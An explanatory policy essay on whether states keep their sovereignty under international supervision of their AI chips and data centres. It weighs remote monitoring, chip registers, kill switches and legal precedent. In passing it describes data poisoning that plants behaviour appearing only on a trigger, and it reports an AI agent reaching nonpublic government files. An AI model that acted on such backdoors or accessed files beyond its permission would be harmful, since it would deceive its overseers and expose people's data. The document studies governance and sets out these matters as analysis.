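# Can states accept international supervision of their AI infrastructure and remain sovereign?

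## What would it mean to supervise a country's AI infrastructure from outside?

International supervision of AI infrastructure is a proposal for an outside body to check, partly remotely, what a country does with the machines it uses to build and run artificial intelligence (AI). It is usually compared to the work of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors check that nuclear material stays in peaceful use. Under some versions the outside body could only monitor the machines, while under others it could also switch them off. All versions bear on sovereignty, roughly a state's freedom from any other state's legal authority, because the machines are on national territory and do a growing share of the nation's work.

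As of December 2026, no international regime supervises countries' AI infrastructure. When UN Secretary-General António Guterres closed a summit on AI safety in Barbados on 23 November, he asked member states only to "begin discussions" on a common framework for managing the risks, as dpa-AFX's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global AI Safety Framework* reported. In September, the leaders of 21 countries had gone a little further, jointly raising the possibility of a new body to verify compliance. In early December, Trager (2026) saw little hope for now of a binding treaty between the United States and China on the pace of AI development, in *Πώς να επιβραδύνετε τον αγώνα της τεχνητής νοημοσύνης*, a *Foreign Affairs* essay in Greek translation. Any assessment of such a regime has to rely on proposals, older regimes for other technologies, and how governments have behaved so far.

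Supporters of supervision point out that harm from frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, can cross borders. In September 2026, the Australian prime minister confirmed that an agent (a model that takes actions through software) from the American company OpenAI had reached nonpublic files on a government health-statistics portal, according to Biometric Update's *Who sets the rules for AI agent identity and accountability?* Supporters add that a state may gain nothing by holding back alone. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) notes that such a state weakens its own AI industry and still faces hazards from other states' systems. Americans who oppose a slowdown often argue that Washington could not make sure China was slowing down too, a view that AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians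 Are* (2026) tries to rebut. These concerns have led to interest in checking compliance, because whether an agreement is politically possible can depend on whether each state can tell that the others comply (Harack, Trager and colleagues, *Verification for International AI Governance*, 2025).

### What AI infrastructure consists of

AI infrastructure means the chips, data centres, cloud services and stored models with which a country builds and runs AI. The chips are mostly graphics processors, or GPUs, which were designed for drawing images but also suit the arithmetic of neural networks. A data centre houses large numbers of them, along with power and cooling equipment. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks these sites, counts neighbouring buildings as one AI data centre when they share an owner or operator and run hardware specialised for AI. Cloud services rent out this capacity over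 a network, so a ministry can run AI on machines in another country. A stored model is a large file of numbers, known as weights, produced by training. Anyone who has the file can copy it and, with enough chips, run it.

Compute is the amount of calculation used to train or run a model, measured in FLOPs, or single arithmetic operations. Training, in which the model learns from data, takes the most compute of any stage of development, while the compute needed to run the finished model (inference) grows with the number of users. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) explain in *How to Catch a GPU* that a rule can limit either the total number of operations or the speed of the machine in operations per second. Ten thousand chips running for ten months do about as much arithmetic as 100,000 chips running for one month, so a limit on speed alone would miss a developer who trains for longer on fewer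 chips.

### Why proposals concentrate on chips and data centres

An outside supervisor could in principle try to control any ingredient of AI, but *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al., 2024) argues that compute is the practical one. Data, algorithms and trained models are intangible, so one person can share them with a thousand others and still have them, and nobody can recall a model's weights once they have left the developer. A chip is a physical object that only one company can hold at a time, and a seller can refuse to ship it. Officials can also count chips and calculate how much computation they could perform, whereas nobody can measure the quality of an algorithm this way.

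Large collections of chips are also hard to hide. AI data centres cost tens of billions of dollars to build, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) estimates that the largest site it tracks, the Anthropic-Amazon centre at New Carlisle, can supply its computers with about 1,037 megawatts (MW), more than the roughly 800 MW that the city of San Diego draws on average. Epoch makes these estimates without entering the buildings, using satellite images, building permits and company statements, and sometimes infers the power from visible cooling equipment.

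The supply chain also depends on a few companies. Koopmanschap and Barten note that one Taiwanese company, TSMC, fabricates almost all advanced logic chips, that only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make the high-bandwidth memory these chips need, and that only the Dutch company ASML makes the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the finest circuits. A supervisor who followed production at these firms would know about nearly every new AI chip before it reached a customer, but could not track software in a comparable way.

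The argument has limits, most of which its proponents acknowledge. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) finds chips similar to nuclear material because both are expensive, countable, useful in peace and war, and made by a few suppliers. But border detectors can pick up radiation from uranium, while chips emit no such signal. By the count Koopmanschap and Barten use, Epoch had located the facilities holding only 15% of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips, though it looked only for large sites. It had traced 15.7 million of the chips to a company. Koopmanschap and Barten expect the search for hidden sites to be the first part of any regime to fail, because better methods may reduce the compute a dangerous model requires, and a smaller site looks like any other building. Sastry and colleagues add that some narrow models, including military ones, could be dangerous with little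 compute. Supervising chips is therefore a way to supervise large-scale AI but works poorly for smaller systems.

### A national data centre as an example

Suppose a middle-sized state has one national data centre with 100,000 high-end chips, and no other large site. Hospitals use it to read scans, companies use it to train and run their own models, and the army uses it to plan supplies and sift intelligence.

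The imaginary centre, with its 100,000 chips, would be large by today's European standards but modest by American ones. The most powerful of the European Union's existing "AI factories" has 25,000 high-performance processors, according to Agence Europe. The EU is now taking bids for up to seven "gigafactories", and Open Future's *The EU has launched a call for tenders for AI Gigafactories* (2026) lists three large sites among them with at least 100,000 chips each. Their intended users are similar to those in the example, and include researchers, public authorities, industry and small firms, according to EuroHPC JU's *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026). Construction is due to begin in 2027. The imaginary centre would hold about half a percent of the world's 20.2 million chips. Koopmanschap and Barten equate 10 MW with roughly 10,000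 chips of the Nvidia H100 class, so the centre would need about 100 MW, a tenth of New Carlisle's power. It would need more with newer chips, which each draw more power.

Other countries would know that this centre exists. Epoch reports that its power estimates fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80% of the time, so an analyst abroad would most likely put a 100 MW site between 71 and 140 MW. The analyst would not learn what the chips were doing. Baker and colleagues call the step from locating a data centre to knowing its use a large leap, and it is larger when one facility runs many jobs at once. To find out whether the army was training a forbidden model, a supervisor would have to inspect a building that also processes patients' records and companies' trade secrets.

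### Four powers inside one word

Supervision covers four powers that a state could grant separately: setting the rules, monitoring, judging whether the state has complied, and responding to breaches. The technical literature deals mainly with monitoring. Koopmanschap and Barten, for example, distinguish an agreement's rules, institutions and technical checks, but assess only the checks and set aside legal, commercial and sovereignty frictions.

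Rules come first because they decide who is supervised. One proposed treaty, which *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) summarises, would allow monitored chips to run existing models but not to train large new ones. The hospitals in the example could go on reading scans, but a company planning to train a large model of its own would have to drop its plans. Baker and colleagues define large-scale computing as the use of thousands of high-end chips over several months, but suggest that a threshold of hundreds of thousands might be more practical. A centre of 100,000 chips is far above the first threshold and below the second, so the choice between them would decide whether this state is supervised.

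An outside body can supervise a facility through on-site inspection, in which its staff visit, or through remote monitoring, in which it keeps watch through data, cameras or devices without staff present. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) rates physical inspection of chips as established but invasive. It rates a technique that checks a chip's location by timing its replies to trusted servers as novel and not invasive. Remote methods spare a state the presence of foreign inspectors, but they may run day and night, after a visit would have ended.

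Suppose a hospital adapts an existing model with ten years of patient data, and the job occupies a fifth of the data centre for a month. Someone has to judge whether that counts as running an existing model or training a new one, because meter readings alone cannot show which it is. Verification means checking that a state keeps an agreed rule, so it includes both the monitoring and this judgement. It may also involve interpreting a refusal to cooperate. Baker and colleagues note that in the nuclear field others may take refusal as a sign of a violation, and that an AI agreement could make refusal itself a breach.

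Outside supervisors usually leave it to others to act on a breach. The IAEA checks compliance and reports apparent violations to states, chiefly through the UN Security Council, but leaves enforcement to them. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* likewise describes its mechanisms as ways to detect violations, not to enforce compliance on their own.

With AI chips, however, one device could both verify a rule and enforce it. Baker and colleagues describe hardware that would do this by refusing to run forbidden jobs. Of the eight detailed proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared, seven include on-site inspectors and four include a kill switch, a control that stops chips from working. A state that had agreed only to monitoring would want to know whether the device it was installing could also enforce rules. Baker and colleagues see this danger and recommend that any enforcement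 through such hardware require the approval of several parties. Remote supervision, in its full sense, means continuing oversight from a distance, with or without the power to act.

### Three possible supervisors

The significance of a supervisory power depends on who holds it. Most proposals are for an international body, which would hold its powers under an agreement signed by the supervised state and other states bound by the same rules. The body would answer, at least formally, to its members.

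In any arrangement between the two largest powers, the supervisor is more likely to be a rival state than an international body. The UN's scientific panel on AI found that two countries hold roughly 90% of the compute behind the world's leading AI systems, according to The Next Web's *UN’s first global AI science panel* (2026). An agreement between the United States and China could consist mostly of each checking the other, perhaps with devices that both had examined. Rivals also watch each other without any agreement. Baker and colleagues count national intelligence work as one of six possible layers of verification, and say a state may be able to do it alone. The middle-sized state would find a rival's access much harder to accept than an international body's, even if both collected the same data, because the rival could use what it learned about the army's work.

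Foreign suppliers can supervise without a treaty, and they are the only supervisors on this list with a track record. In June 2026 the US government directed Anthropic, an American AI company, to suspend foreign nationals' access to its models Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone for 18 days, according to Biometric Update. Members of the Dutch parliament asked their government whether European users had lost a frontier model solely through a domestic American decision, with no European say and no possibility of appeal. The state secretary, Aerdts (2026), answered yes, and added that all users had lost access. The US government set the rule, judged the risk and ordered the remedy, and a private company carried it out, without anyone in the Netherlands having consented to supervision.

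A national data centre reduces that exposure without ending it. The models that Anthropic withdrew ran as a service under the company's control, whereas a state that keeps chips and weights in its own building can go on using them after a supplier turns hostile, at least until it needs replacements. Its next chips will come from the same few firms. The European Commission has signed letters of intent with the American companies AMD, Nvidia and Qualcomm to help the gigafactory builders obtain hardware, according to El Derecho's *Bruselas amplía la convocatoria para las gigafactorías de IA de la UE*. Stanford HAI's *The AI Sovereignty Paradox* (2026), drawing on a survey of the "sovereign AI" products that technology companies sell to governments, reports that even among the smaller firms outside the United States, few are fully domestic and most rely on Nvidia chips, American cloud partners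 or foreign models. The middle-sized state would therefore depend on outsiders before it signed any supervision agreement, so international supervision should be compared with that dependence, not with a state that runs its AI entirely alone.

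## When does an international obligation cost a state its sovereignty?

Sovereignty has a legal meaning and a practical one, and supervision of a country's AI infrastructure could affect them differently. A state has legal sovereignty when no other state has legal authority over it. It has effective control when it can decide what happens on its territory and carry out the decision. For example, the American order that made Anthropic withdraw two models placed no duty on the Dutch state, so the Netherlands lost no legal sovereignty, but no Dutch official could restore the service. A supervision treaty could instead add legal duties while giving a state more say over the AI it depends on.

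International courts have mostly ruled on legal sovereignty. For a century they have held that a state keeps it when it makes a binding promise, even a very inconvenient one, but loses it when it comes under another state's legal authority. By this test, a state that promises to report on a data centre clearly keeps its legal sovereignty, but the answer is less clear if it accepts a device that lets a foreign body shut the data centre down.

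### Binding promises

In March 1921 the British steamship *Wimbledon* arrived at the Kiel Canal with 4,200 tons of munitions and artillery stores for the Polish naval base at Danzig. Germany had declared itself neutral in the war between Poland and Soviet Russia and had banned the transit of arms to either side, so the canal's director turned the ship away. It waited eleven days, then took the longer route around Denmark. Article 380 of the 1919 Treaty of Versailles required Germany to keep the canal open to the ships of every nation at peace with it, so Britain, France, Italy and Japan sued Germany before the Permanent Court of International Justice, the forerunner of the International Court of Justice.

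In the Permanent Court of International Justice's *Case of the S.S. "Wimbledon"* (1923), Germany argued that the right to act as a neutral was an essential part of its sovereignty, which it could not have given up in advance. Nine of the twelve judges disagreed, and Germany had to pay about 140,000 francs in compensation. The judges accepted that such a treaty obligation restricts how a state uses its sovereign rights, but they did not consider this an abandonment of sovereignty, because "the right of entering into international engagements is an attribute of State sovereignty". Similarly, an adult who signs a contract has less freedom afterwards, but only someone with full legal standing could have signed it.

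The judges also said that a court should read such a promise narrowly when its wording is unclear, because it limits sovereign rights, but that a state must keep to plain wording even if the result is awkward. A state that signed a clear limit on large training runs could not escape it later by arguing that national defence is too important to limit, unless it had negotiated an exception.

A second case from 1923 concerned which matters a state may keep to itself. In November 1921 France issued nationality decrees in Tunis and in its zone of Morocco, both French protectorates, and applied them to people whom Britain regarded as British subjects. France refused arbitration, and the League of Nations asked the Permanent Court of International Justice for an opinion, *Advisory Opinion No. 4*. The League's Council could make no recommendation on a dispute that fell solely within one state's domestic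 jurisdiction, and France argued that nationality was such a matter. The judges answered that whether a matter is domestic is "an essentially relative question" that depends on how international relations develop, as quoted in the University of Melbourne's case summary, *Advisory Opinion No. 4 (Nationality Decrees issued in Tunis and Morocco)*. Nationality was normally a domestic matter, but France had made treaties that touched on it and could not decide alone what they meant.

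The UN Charter protects the same domestic sphere. Article 2(1) bases the organisation on the sovereign equality of its members, and Article 2(7) bars it from intervening in matters essentially within a state's domestic jurisdiction. On the 1923 reasoning, the limits of that sphere change as states sign treaties. How a country runs its national data centre is now mostly its own affair. If it agreed to an international limit on training runs, other parties could properly ask whether it was keeping to the limit, but they would gain no right to ask how the hospitals that use the centre treat their patients.

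A state has no general duty to limit its AI unless it has agreed to do so. The closest authority is *Nicaragua v. United States* (1986), in which the United States defended its actions partly by pointing to Nicaragua's military build-up. The International Court of Justice held (paragraph 269) that international law does not limit a sovereign state's level of armaments except where the state has accepted a limit, by treaty or otherwise. Chips are not armaments, but a state can hardly have a stronger duty to limit them than to limit weapons, since chips also have civilian uses such as reading hospital scans.

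Article 2(7) of the UN Charter exempts the Security Council's enforcement measures from its ban on UN intervention in domestic matters, and the Council's decisions bind all UN members. The Council could in principle declare a country's AI programme a threat to the peace and require the country to restrict it. Members accepted this power when they joined the UN, so the duty to comply still rests on consent, though that consent was very general and most members gave it decades before anyone built a large AI model. The five permanent members can veto any such measure against themselves.

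### Anzilotti's test

In 1931, Austria agreed to form a customs union with Germany, a far larger neighbour that many Austrians wanted to join. Austria's peace treaty barred it from giving up its independence without the consent of the League of Nations' Council. In 1922, when other countries rescued its finances, it had also promised in a protocol signed at Geneva not to threaten its economic independence by granting any one state special advantages. Under the customs union, Austria and Germany would have the same tariff law, divide the revenue, and negotiate trade treaties together as far as possible, but each would keep its own customs administration. An arbitration committee with equal numbers from both sides would settle disputes. Either state could leave after three years, or sooner if it thought a ruling harmed its vital economic interests.

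In *Customs Régime between Germany and Austria* (1931), the Permanent Court of International Justice had to decide whether Austria could form a customs union with Germany without the consent of the League of Nations Council. The Court took independence to mean that Austria continued as a separate state with the sole right of decision in all matters. Austria would give up its independence if it subordinated its will to that of another power or a particular group of powers. No judge thought the customs union went that far. The Court's main reasons were that Austria would still have its own government and administration and could end the treaty.

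The Court nevertheless found, by eight votes to seven, that the union would break the Geneva promise, because it gave Germany special advantages that threatened Austria's economic independence. According to an editorial comment of the time, *The Customs Union Advisory Opinion*, seven of the eight judges in the majority also saw a breach of the peace treaty, but the eighth, Judge de Bustamante, apparently did not.

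One of the seven, the Italian judge Dionisio Anzilotti, set out the test most useful for AI supervision in his *Individual Opinion by M. Anzilotti*. Under this test, a state is independent if it is subject to no authority except international law. A dependent state, such as a protectorate, must legally submit to a superior state that "can legally impose its will" on it. Treaty restrictions do not make a state dependent, "however extensive and burdensome" they are, so long as they do not put it under another state's legal authority. Practical dependence, which Anzilotti saw growing everywhere, does not take away a state's legal independence either. He found it hard to see how a treaty between equals, containing only reciprocal duties, could make one state subordinate to another.

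Anzilotti still voted against the union, because Austria had made an unusual promise to avoid even acts that only endangered its independence. He treated whether an act did so as a question of fact. Germany's economy was much stronger than Austria's, and closer economic ties would strengthen the popular movement in both countries for political union. He thought the same customs union with Czechoslovakia would quite probably have raised no difficulty.

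The seven dissenting judges shared most of this legal theory. In their *Dissenting Opinion*, Adatci, Kellogg and colleagues wrote that a state can accept limits on its freedom without losing independence, provided it does not give up its "organic powers", and that practically no sovereign state is free of all treaty duties. They objected that the majority had never explained how the customs union would endanger Austria, and that political consequences were outside the Court's competence. The first objection is fair as applied to the Court's own opinion, which devotes little more than a sentence to the danger. Anzilotti answered the second by arguing that the Court could not apply Austria's promise without predicting consequences, so it had to predict them or decline the case.

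Most states have made no promise like Austria's. A government considering AI supervision therefore passes the legal test as long as no other state gains legal authority over it, even if a powerful member of the regime would probably come to dominate in practice. Whether to run that risk is a political decision. The legal test can miss outside pressure. In 1931, Austria and Germany abandoned the customs union after heavy French financial pressure, before the Court gave its opinion, yet Austria kept its legal independence throughout.

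Anzilotti's test is harder to apply to an international body, which is neither another state nor simply international law. The best early example is the European Commission of the Danube. The European powers set it up in the nineteenth century to keep the mouths of the river navigable. According to the International Water Law Project's *Case Relating to the Jurisdiction of the European Commission of the Danube*, the commission was meant to be a temporary technical body, but later treaties extended its life and widened its mandate. By 1878 it was exercising powers on Romanian territory "in complete independence of the territorial authority", although Romania had a seat on it. In 1927 the Permanent Court upheld the commission's powers over a disputed stretch of the river by nine votes to one. The judges reasoned that restrictions a state has accepted by treaty do not infringe its sovereignty.

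An AI supervisor could therefore have strong powers inside a country without ending its legal sovereignty. The doubtful cases are those where the body is a front for a few members. Anzilotti wrote of the authority of another state "or group of States", and the Court's definition also mentions a particular group of powers. A body that applied one published rule to all its members would look like it was applying international law. The arrangement would look much more like subordination if three large states could use their votes to order a smaller member to shut down its chips, at their discretion and without facing the same orders themselves.

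### Remote access without consent

In the cases so far, the state had agreed to the access and limits. Governments disagree on whether a foreign intelligence agency breaks international law merely by entering a data centre's network without the state's consent. Masahiro Kurosaki (2026), a Japanese international lawyer who has advised his government, compares their positions in a Lawfare essay, also titled *The AI Sovereignty Paradox*.

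France and the African Union hold that a state breaches another's sovereignty whenever it accesses computer systems on that state's territory without authorisation, whatever the effects. The African Union's common position represents 55 states, which have mostly been targets of such operations. Austria took a similar position in 2024 and applied it to industrial espionage.

Most Western states take an effects-based view, as does the *Tallinn Manual 2.0*, an expert study of how international law applies to cyber operations. On this view, sovereignty is a binding rule that an intrusion breaks only if it causes physical damage, disables systems, or interferes with inherently governmental functions. Japan holds a version of this view, and its cyber defence law relies on the freedom it leaves to intrude without breaking the rule.

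Britain does not accept that sovereignty is yet a separate rule for cyber operations. It relies on the ban on intervention, which generally covers only coercive acts. The United States has said that a cyber operation may violate international law "in certain circumstances", but has not taken a position on whether sovereignty is a separate rule. Kurosaki attributes both positions to the interests of intelligence agencies, whose own covert intrusions abroad would be unlawful under the French and African view.

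These differences matter for AI because the most serious intrusions may cause no visible damage. A thief who copies a model's weights leaves the original working normally. Someone who corrupts training data can plant behaviour that appears only in response to a particular trigger, perhaps months later. Under the effects-based view, the victim may have no effects to cite at the time of the intrusion, and under the British view it may never have a legal claim. Its response is also limited, because a state can take countermeasures (acts that would otherwise be illegal) only against a breach of international law. If there is no breach, as Kurosaki points out, the state is left with lawful but unfriendly steps such as sanctions, or with a contested plea of necessity.

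Kurosaki thinks customary law is moving towards the French and African view, partly because governments that now treat model weights as national security assets will want them protected. Governments do have that incentive, but there is less evidence that the law is changing. A customary rule requires states to act consistently because they believe the law demands it, and the states with the most capable cyber forces have not accepted the stricter rule. China and Russia defend "cyber sovereignty" in public while other governments accuse them of large intrusions. Kurosaki replies, following the *Nicaragua* judgment, that a state does not weaken a rule by breaking it while denying the act. This argument helps explain how an existing rule survives violations, but it is much weaker support for the claim that a new rule has formed.

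Consent avoids most of this dispute. If a foreign agency broke into the control system of the national data centre in the running example to copy hourly readings of its electricity use, France and the African Union would call the act illegal. Under the effects-based view it would probably be lawful, and Britain would see no coercion. If the state had agreed by treaty to send the same readings to a supervisor, all of these governments would accept that the supervisor was entitled to them. Under Article 20 of the International Law Commission's 2001 articles on state responsibility, valid consent makes an otherwise wrongful act lawful, as long as the act stays within the limits of the consent.

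Those limits may matter as much to the state as the permission does to the supervisor. Suppose the monitoring device also copied the names of the army's computing jobs. With a treaty, the state could point to the clause that allowed only electricity readings, instead of having to argue about which theory of cyber sovereignty is right. A treaty could also forbid the parties to collect the data in any other way. A supervision agreement could therefore give a state more legal protection than it has today if its rivals already watch it and regard that as lawful.

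### Consenting to a protectorate

If consent makes restrictions compatible with sovereignty, a state could seemingly sign away everything and still count as sovereign. Panama's 1903 treaty with the United States is a near example. Panama granted the United States "in perpetuity the use, occupation and control" of a strip of land for a canal. Inside the strip, the United States would have all the powers it would possess "if it were the sovereign", and Panama would exercise none. The judges in the *Wimbledon* case described this treaty without suggesting that it was invalid.

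The objection defeats the view that a state stays sovereign as long as it consents. Consent makes a transfer of authority lawful, but whether the state is still sovereign afterwards depends on what it has transferred. Anzilotti wrote that ordinary international law leaves a state free to renounce its independence and even its existence, for example by putting itself under another's authority. A country that signs a treaty of protection exercises its sovereignty in signing and then loses it. Panama gave up authority only over the Canal Zone, a strip of its territory, and remained a state elsewhere. A similar grant over a single building would cover very little territory, but a country with one large data centre could hand over most of its AI capacity that way.

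A harder version of the objection is that a state could lose its sovereignty gradually. It might agree to electricity readings, then to inspectors, then to a device that can slow its chips, and find after ten years that it had given up something it would never have given up all at once. The Danube commission grew in roughly this way, through successive treaties. Anzilotti's test is poorly suited to such a process because it depends on a legal relation of superior and subordinate, which may never be written down. The dissenters' test works better here because it depends on whether the state still exercises its own judgment in governing its territory. But it is also vaguer, and reasonable people could disagree about when a state had stopped doing so.

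Consent must also be genuine. Article 52 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties (1969) voids any treaty obtained by the threat or use of force in violation of the UN Charter's principles. Germany signed the Versailles treaty under threat of renewed war, but the *Wimbledon* judges treated its promise as an ordinary contract. International law then had no general ban on force, so a conqueror could impose a valid peace. Today, a state that forced another to accept supervision by threatening to bomb its data centres could not rely on the resulting treaty unless the Security Council had authorised the threat.

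Article 52 does not cover economic pressure. The conference that adopted the convention condemned political and economic coercion only in a separate declaration. If a state accepts supervision because the main chip producers will not sell to states that refuse it, its consent is legally valid. Many would hesitate to call that consent free, and weaker states are likely to face this choice more often than strong ones.

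### Autonomy, control and standing

In *Sovereignty: Organized Hypocrisy* (1999), the political scientist Stephen Krasner separated four meanings of sovereignty. Domestic sovereignty is a government's actual control within its country. Interdependence sovereignty is its ability to control what crosses its borders. International legal sovereignty is recognition by other states. Westphalian sovereignty, named after the European peace settlement of 1648, is the exclusion of outside authority from a state's territory. A state can have one without another. For example, collapsed states that still hold seats at the UN have recognition but little domestic control.

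The distinction explains much of the disagreement over supervision. A lawyer can truthfully tell a parliament that signing the treaty leaves the country's international legal sovereignty untouched, since only a recognised state can sign it. An opponent would also be right that the treaty reduces Westphalian sovereignty by giving a foreign body authority in a national facility. Krasner holds that a state can compromise this kind of sovereignty by inviting outside authority in, as well as by being invaded. The country's interdependence sovereignty might increase if the regime helped it track chips or limited dangerous AI abroad that could harm its citizens.

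Karen Litfin, who studied environmental treaties, gave a more direct account of such exchanges in *Sovereignty in World Ecopolitics* (1997). She divided sovereignty into autonomy (independence in making policy), control (the ability to produce an effect) and legitimacy (the recognised right to make rules). In a "sovereignty bargain", a state gives up some of one to gain more of another. No country can protect the ozone layer alone, for instance, so one that accepts limits on its chemical industry loses autonomy but gains some control over the outcome. The middle-sized state with its data centre might make the same kind of bargain by giving up very large training runs if the leading AI powers accepted limits too.

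In this bargain, the middle-sized state loses autonomy at once, but its gain in control depends entirely on other states' compliance. If the United States and China stayed outside, or if nobody could verify their compliance, the state would have given up autonomy for almost no gain in control. A government can also win approval abroad for accepting inspections while its own citizens come to trust it less, and Litfin's scheme has no common unit for weighing that gain against that loss.

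In *The New Sovereignty* (1995), the lawyers Abram Chayes and Antonia Handler Chayes argued that sovereignty had come to consist mainly in being a member in good standing of the international regimes that shape most of what a state does. A country that stays out of trade, aviation and banking agreements is formally free but can do very little. This suggests that a state outside an AI supervision regime might lose more sovereignty than one inside it, especially if members shared chips and models only with each other. The argument describes real pressures well but is less useful for judging when they become unfair, because it seems to imply that a small state with no realistic way to stay out gains sovereignty by giving in.

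How much sovereignty a member state gives up depends on how the regime makes decisions. States delegate sovereignty when they give an independent body power to act for them, for example by letting international inspectors write reports that no government can edit. They pool sovereignty when they decide jointly, often by vote, so that a majority can bind a state against its will. A supervisory body could combine the two by having independent technical staff collect readings and a council of member states vote on how to interpret them.

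An older tradition holds that sovereignty cannot be divided, so a state that shares it is no longer sovereign. The French jurist Jean Bodin wrote in 1576 that sovereign power must be absolute and perpetual. In his view, someone who holds power for a fixed term is not sovereign, because whoever can enforce the limit stands above them. Thomas Hobbes argued in *Leviathan* (1651) that final authority must rest in one place, because if two authorities disagreed, nobody could settle the dispute.

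Federal countries and the European Union have divided authority for decades without the disorder Hobbes feared, so his account is wrong as a description of the modern world. But every treaty must still answer his question of who settles a disagreement, and the designers of the Austro-German customs union gave that role to an arbitration committee. Bodin's point about time limits can reassure a state that delegates a power. If the state can take the power back, the body exercising it acts on the state's behalf and is not its superior.

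### Six questions for any arrangement

The cases and theories suggest six questions to ask of any supervision agreement. The first is whether the state consented freely, which depends on its real alternatives as well as on the legal minimum in Article 52. The second is how narrow the agreement's scope is. The *Wimbledon* judges were considering a promise about particular acts, while the Danube commission shows that a mandate can widen. The third is what information leaves the state. Consent makes a flow of data lawful only within the limits of that consent, so the state needs to know exactly what those limits are. The fourth is who judges disputes, since Hobbes argued that a judge placed above the sovereign becomes the new sovereign. The fifth is who can act. Anzilotti's superior state is one that can legally impose its will, so a power to enforce matters more than a power to observe. The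 sixth is whether the state can leave. The Permanent Court gave the right to end the customs union as a reason why Austria would remain independent.

The running example can be tested with two imaginary agreements. In the first, many states sign a treaty that limits the size of training runs and set up an international body to monitor compliance. In the second, the government of the country that makes the chips allows their export to the middle-sized state only if it can monitor them and switch them off. The monitoring devices collect the same data in both cases.

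| Question | Treaty with an international body | Agreement with the chip maker's government |
|---|---|---|
| Was consent free? | Yes in law; less so in practice if non-members cannot buy chips | Yes in law, but the state had no other supplier |
| How narrow is the scope? | Training runs above an agreed size | Any use that the foreign government considers a security risk |
| What information leaves? | Electricity use and the number of chips working together, sent to the body's staff | The same data, sent to one government, which may use it to study the army's work |
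| Who judges? | A panel that the member states appoint together | The foreign government |
| Who can act? | Member states, by lawful measures after the panel reports | The foreign government, by switching the chips off |
| Can the state leave? | Yes, with a year's notice, and it keeps its chips | Only by replacing the chips |

The treaty takes away some of the state's autonomy but easily passes Anzilotti's test. The loss would be most noticeable when the panel ruled against the state. For example, if the panel classed the hospital's month-long job as forbidden training and the state's own experts disagreed, the state would have to accept the ruling or leave the treaty.

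The agreement with the chip maker's government is far more intrusive, but it might also pass the legal test. If it obliged the state to obey the foreign government's orders about its data centre, the state would be legally subordinate in that field. A careful drafter could avoid this by making the shutdown power a condition of sale, with no duty to obey anyone. The state's hospitals and army could still lose their computing overnight, but in law the state would only depend on a supplier, which Anzilotti regarded as irrelevant to independence.

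A treaty can also move towards the second arrangement over time. If the members later voted to let the panel switch chips off, only one answer in the table would change, but the army could then lose its planning system because of a foreign body's decision. The right to leave with a year's notice would come too late to help much.

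## What would a remote supervisor see, and could it switch machines off?

With today's methods, a remote supervisor could count the chips in the national data centre, estimate where they are and meter their electricity. It could not reliably tell which model the army had trained, or on what data. Researchers have designed equipment to check such things while keeping army files and patients' scans inside the country, but nobody has built a complete system. Much of what a state would give up depends on engineering choices, such as where a device analyses its readings and whether it can send anything beyond its conclusion.

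Baker and colleagues sort the possible verification methods into six layers. Three use equipment: security features inside the AI chips, devices on the cables that connect the chips, and sensors that measure physical signals such as electric current. The other three rely on people: whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and national intelligence agencies. Each layer, fully developed, should be able to verify an agreement without the others, so a cheat would have to defeat all six. For every layer, the operator first declares its chips and the jobs they ran, and the verifier then checks whether the declaration is accurate and complete.

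The layers of verification that rely on people need little new technology, so a regime could start with them. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to its model GPT-4, and any of them might have reported a violation. In the whistleblower programme that Baker and colleagues outline, staff could confidentially read some of their employer's declarations and would regularly meet the verifier's officials in person. Their testimony would leave the country, and the state could not reduce it to a "yes" or "no", although it could insist on a narrow list of questions. Baker and colleagues are unsure how reliable these methods are, because that depends on how loyal staff are and how many of them know of a violation. That number will fall as AI takes over more engineering work.

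In July 2025, Harack and colleagues judged that states could already verify an agreement to pool money or chips for a shared project. With five years of serious effort, states could also verify rules on what data centres compute, but rules on AI-enabled weapons would still be very hard to verify. Seventeen months later, progress on verifying data centre rules consists mostly of designs and small experiments.

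### Counting and locating chips

The least intrusive method is a register of chips. Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight detailed proposals, and seven include one. The most detailed draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American group that wants to stop the development of superintelligence, meaning AI that surpasses humans at every cognitive task. The treaty would give each state 120 days to send abroad a list of its larger groups of chips, with their locations, types and serial numbers. The state would update the list every 90 days and need approval to move any of the chips.

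Baker and colleagues consider such a list much less sensitive than information about what the chips do, because a rival cannot use it to build a model. The list could help an enemy choose targets, but the United States and the Soviet Union accepted the same risk when they told each other where their nuclear bases were. Scher and colleagues see an advantage in chips being gathered in known places, where they are easier to strike, because the prospect of a strike would deter cheating. The middle-sized state would benefit less from this deterrence than a great power, because it could not threaten anyone else's data centres in return.

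Someone also has to check that the chips are where the register puts them. Inspectors can visit and compare serial numbers, or an auditor abroad can direct local staff around the building by live video, though this would also show foreign officials details such as the layout of the server rooms. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* also proposes asking the owner to send randomly chosen chips to a nearby American embassy or consulate within 24 to 48 hours. If 1% of the national data centre's chips had gone missing, a request for 300 at random would have a 95% chance of including at least one of them. The burden would be small, because the centre would have to replace about 450 chips a year anyway if it replaced them at the same rate as one American computing centre, about 0.45% a year.

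A supervisor can do part of this work without a visit by timing a chip's replies to trusted servers. The check relies on a secret key inside each advanced chip, which lets the chip prove its identity. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres in a thousandth of a second, so a chip that answers within two thousandths must be within about 200 kilometres of the server. The server, which may be abroad, does the calculation, and the supervisor learns the chip's identity, its approximate position and that it is switched on.

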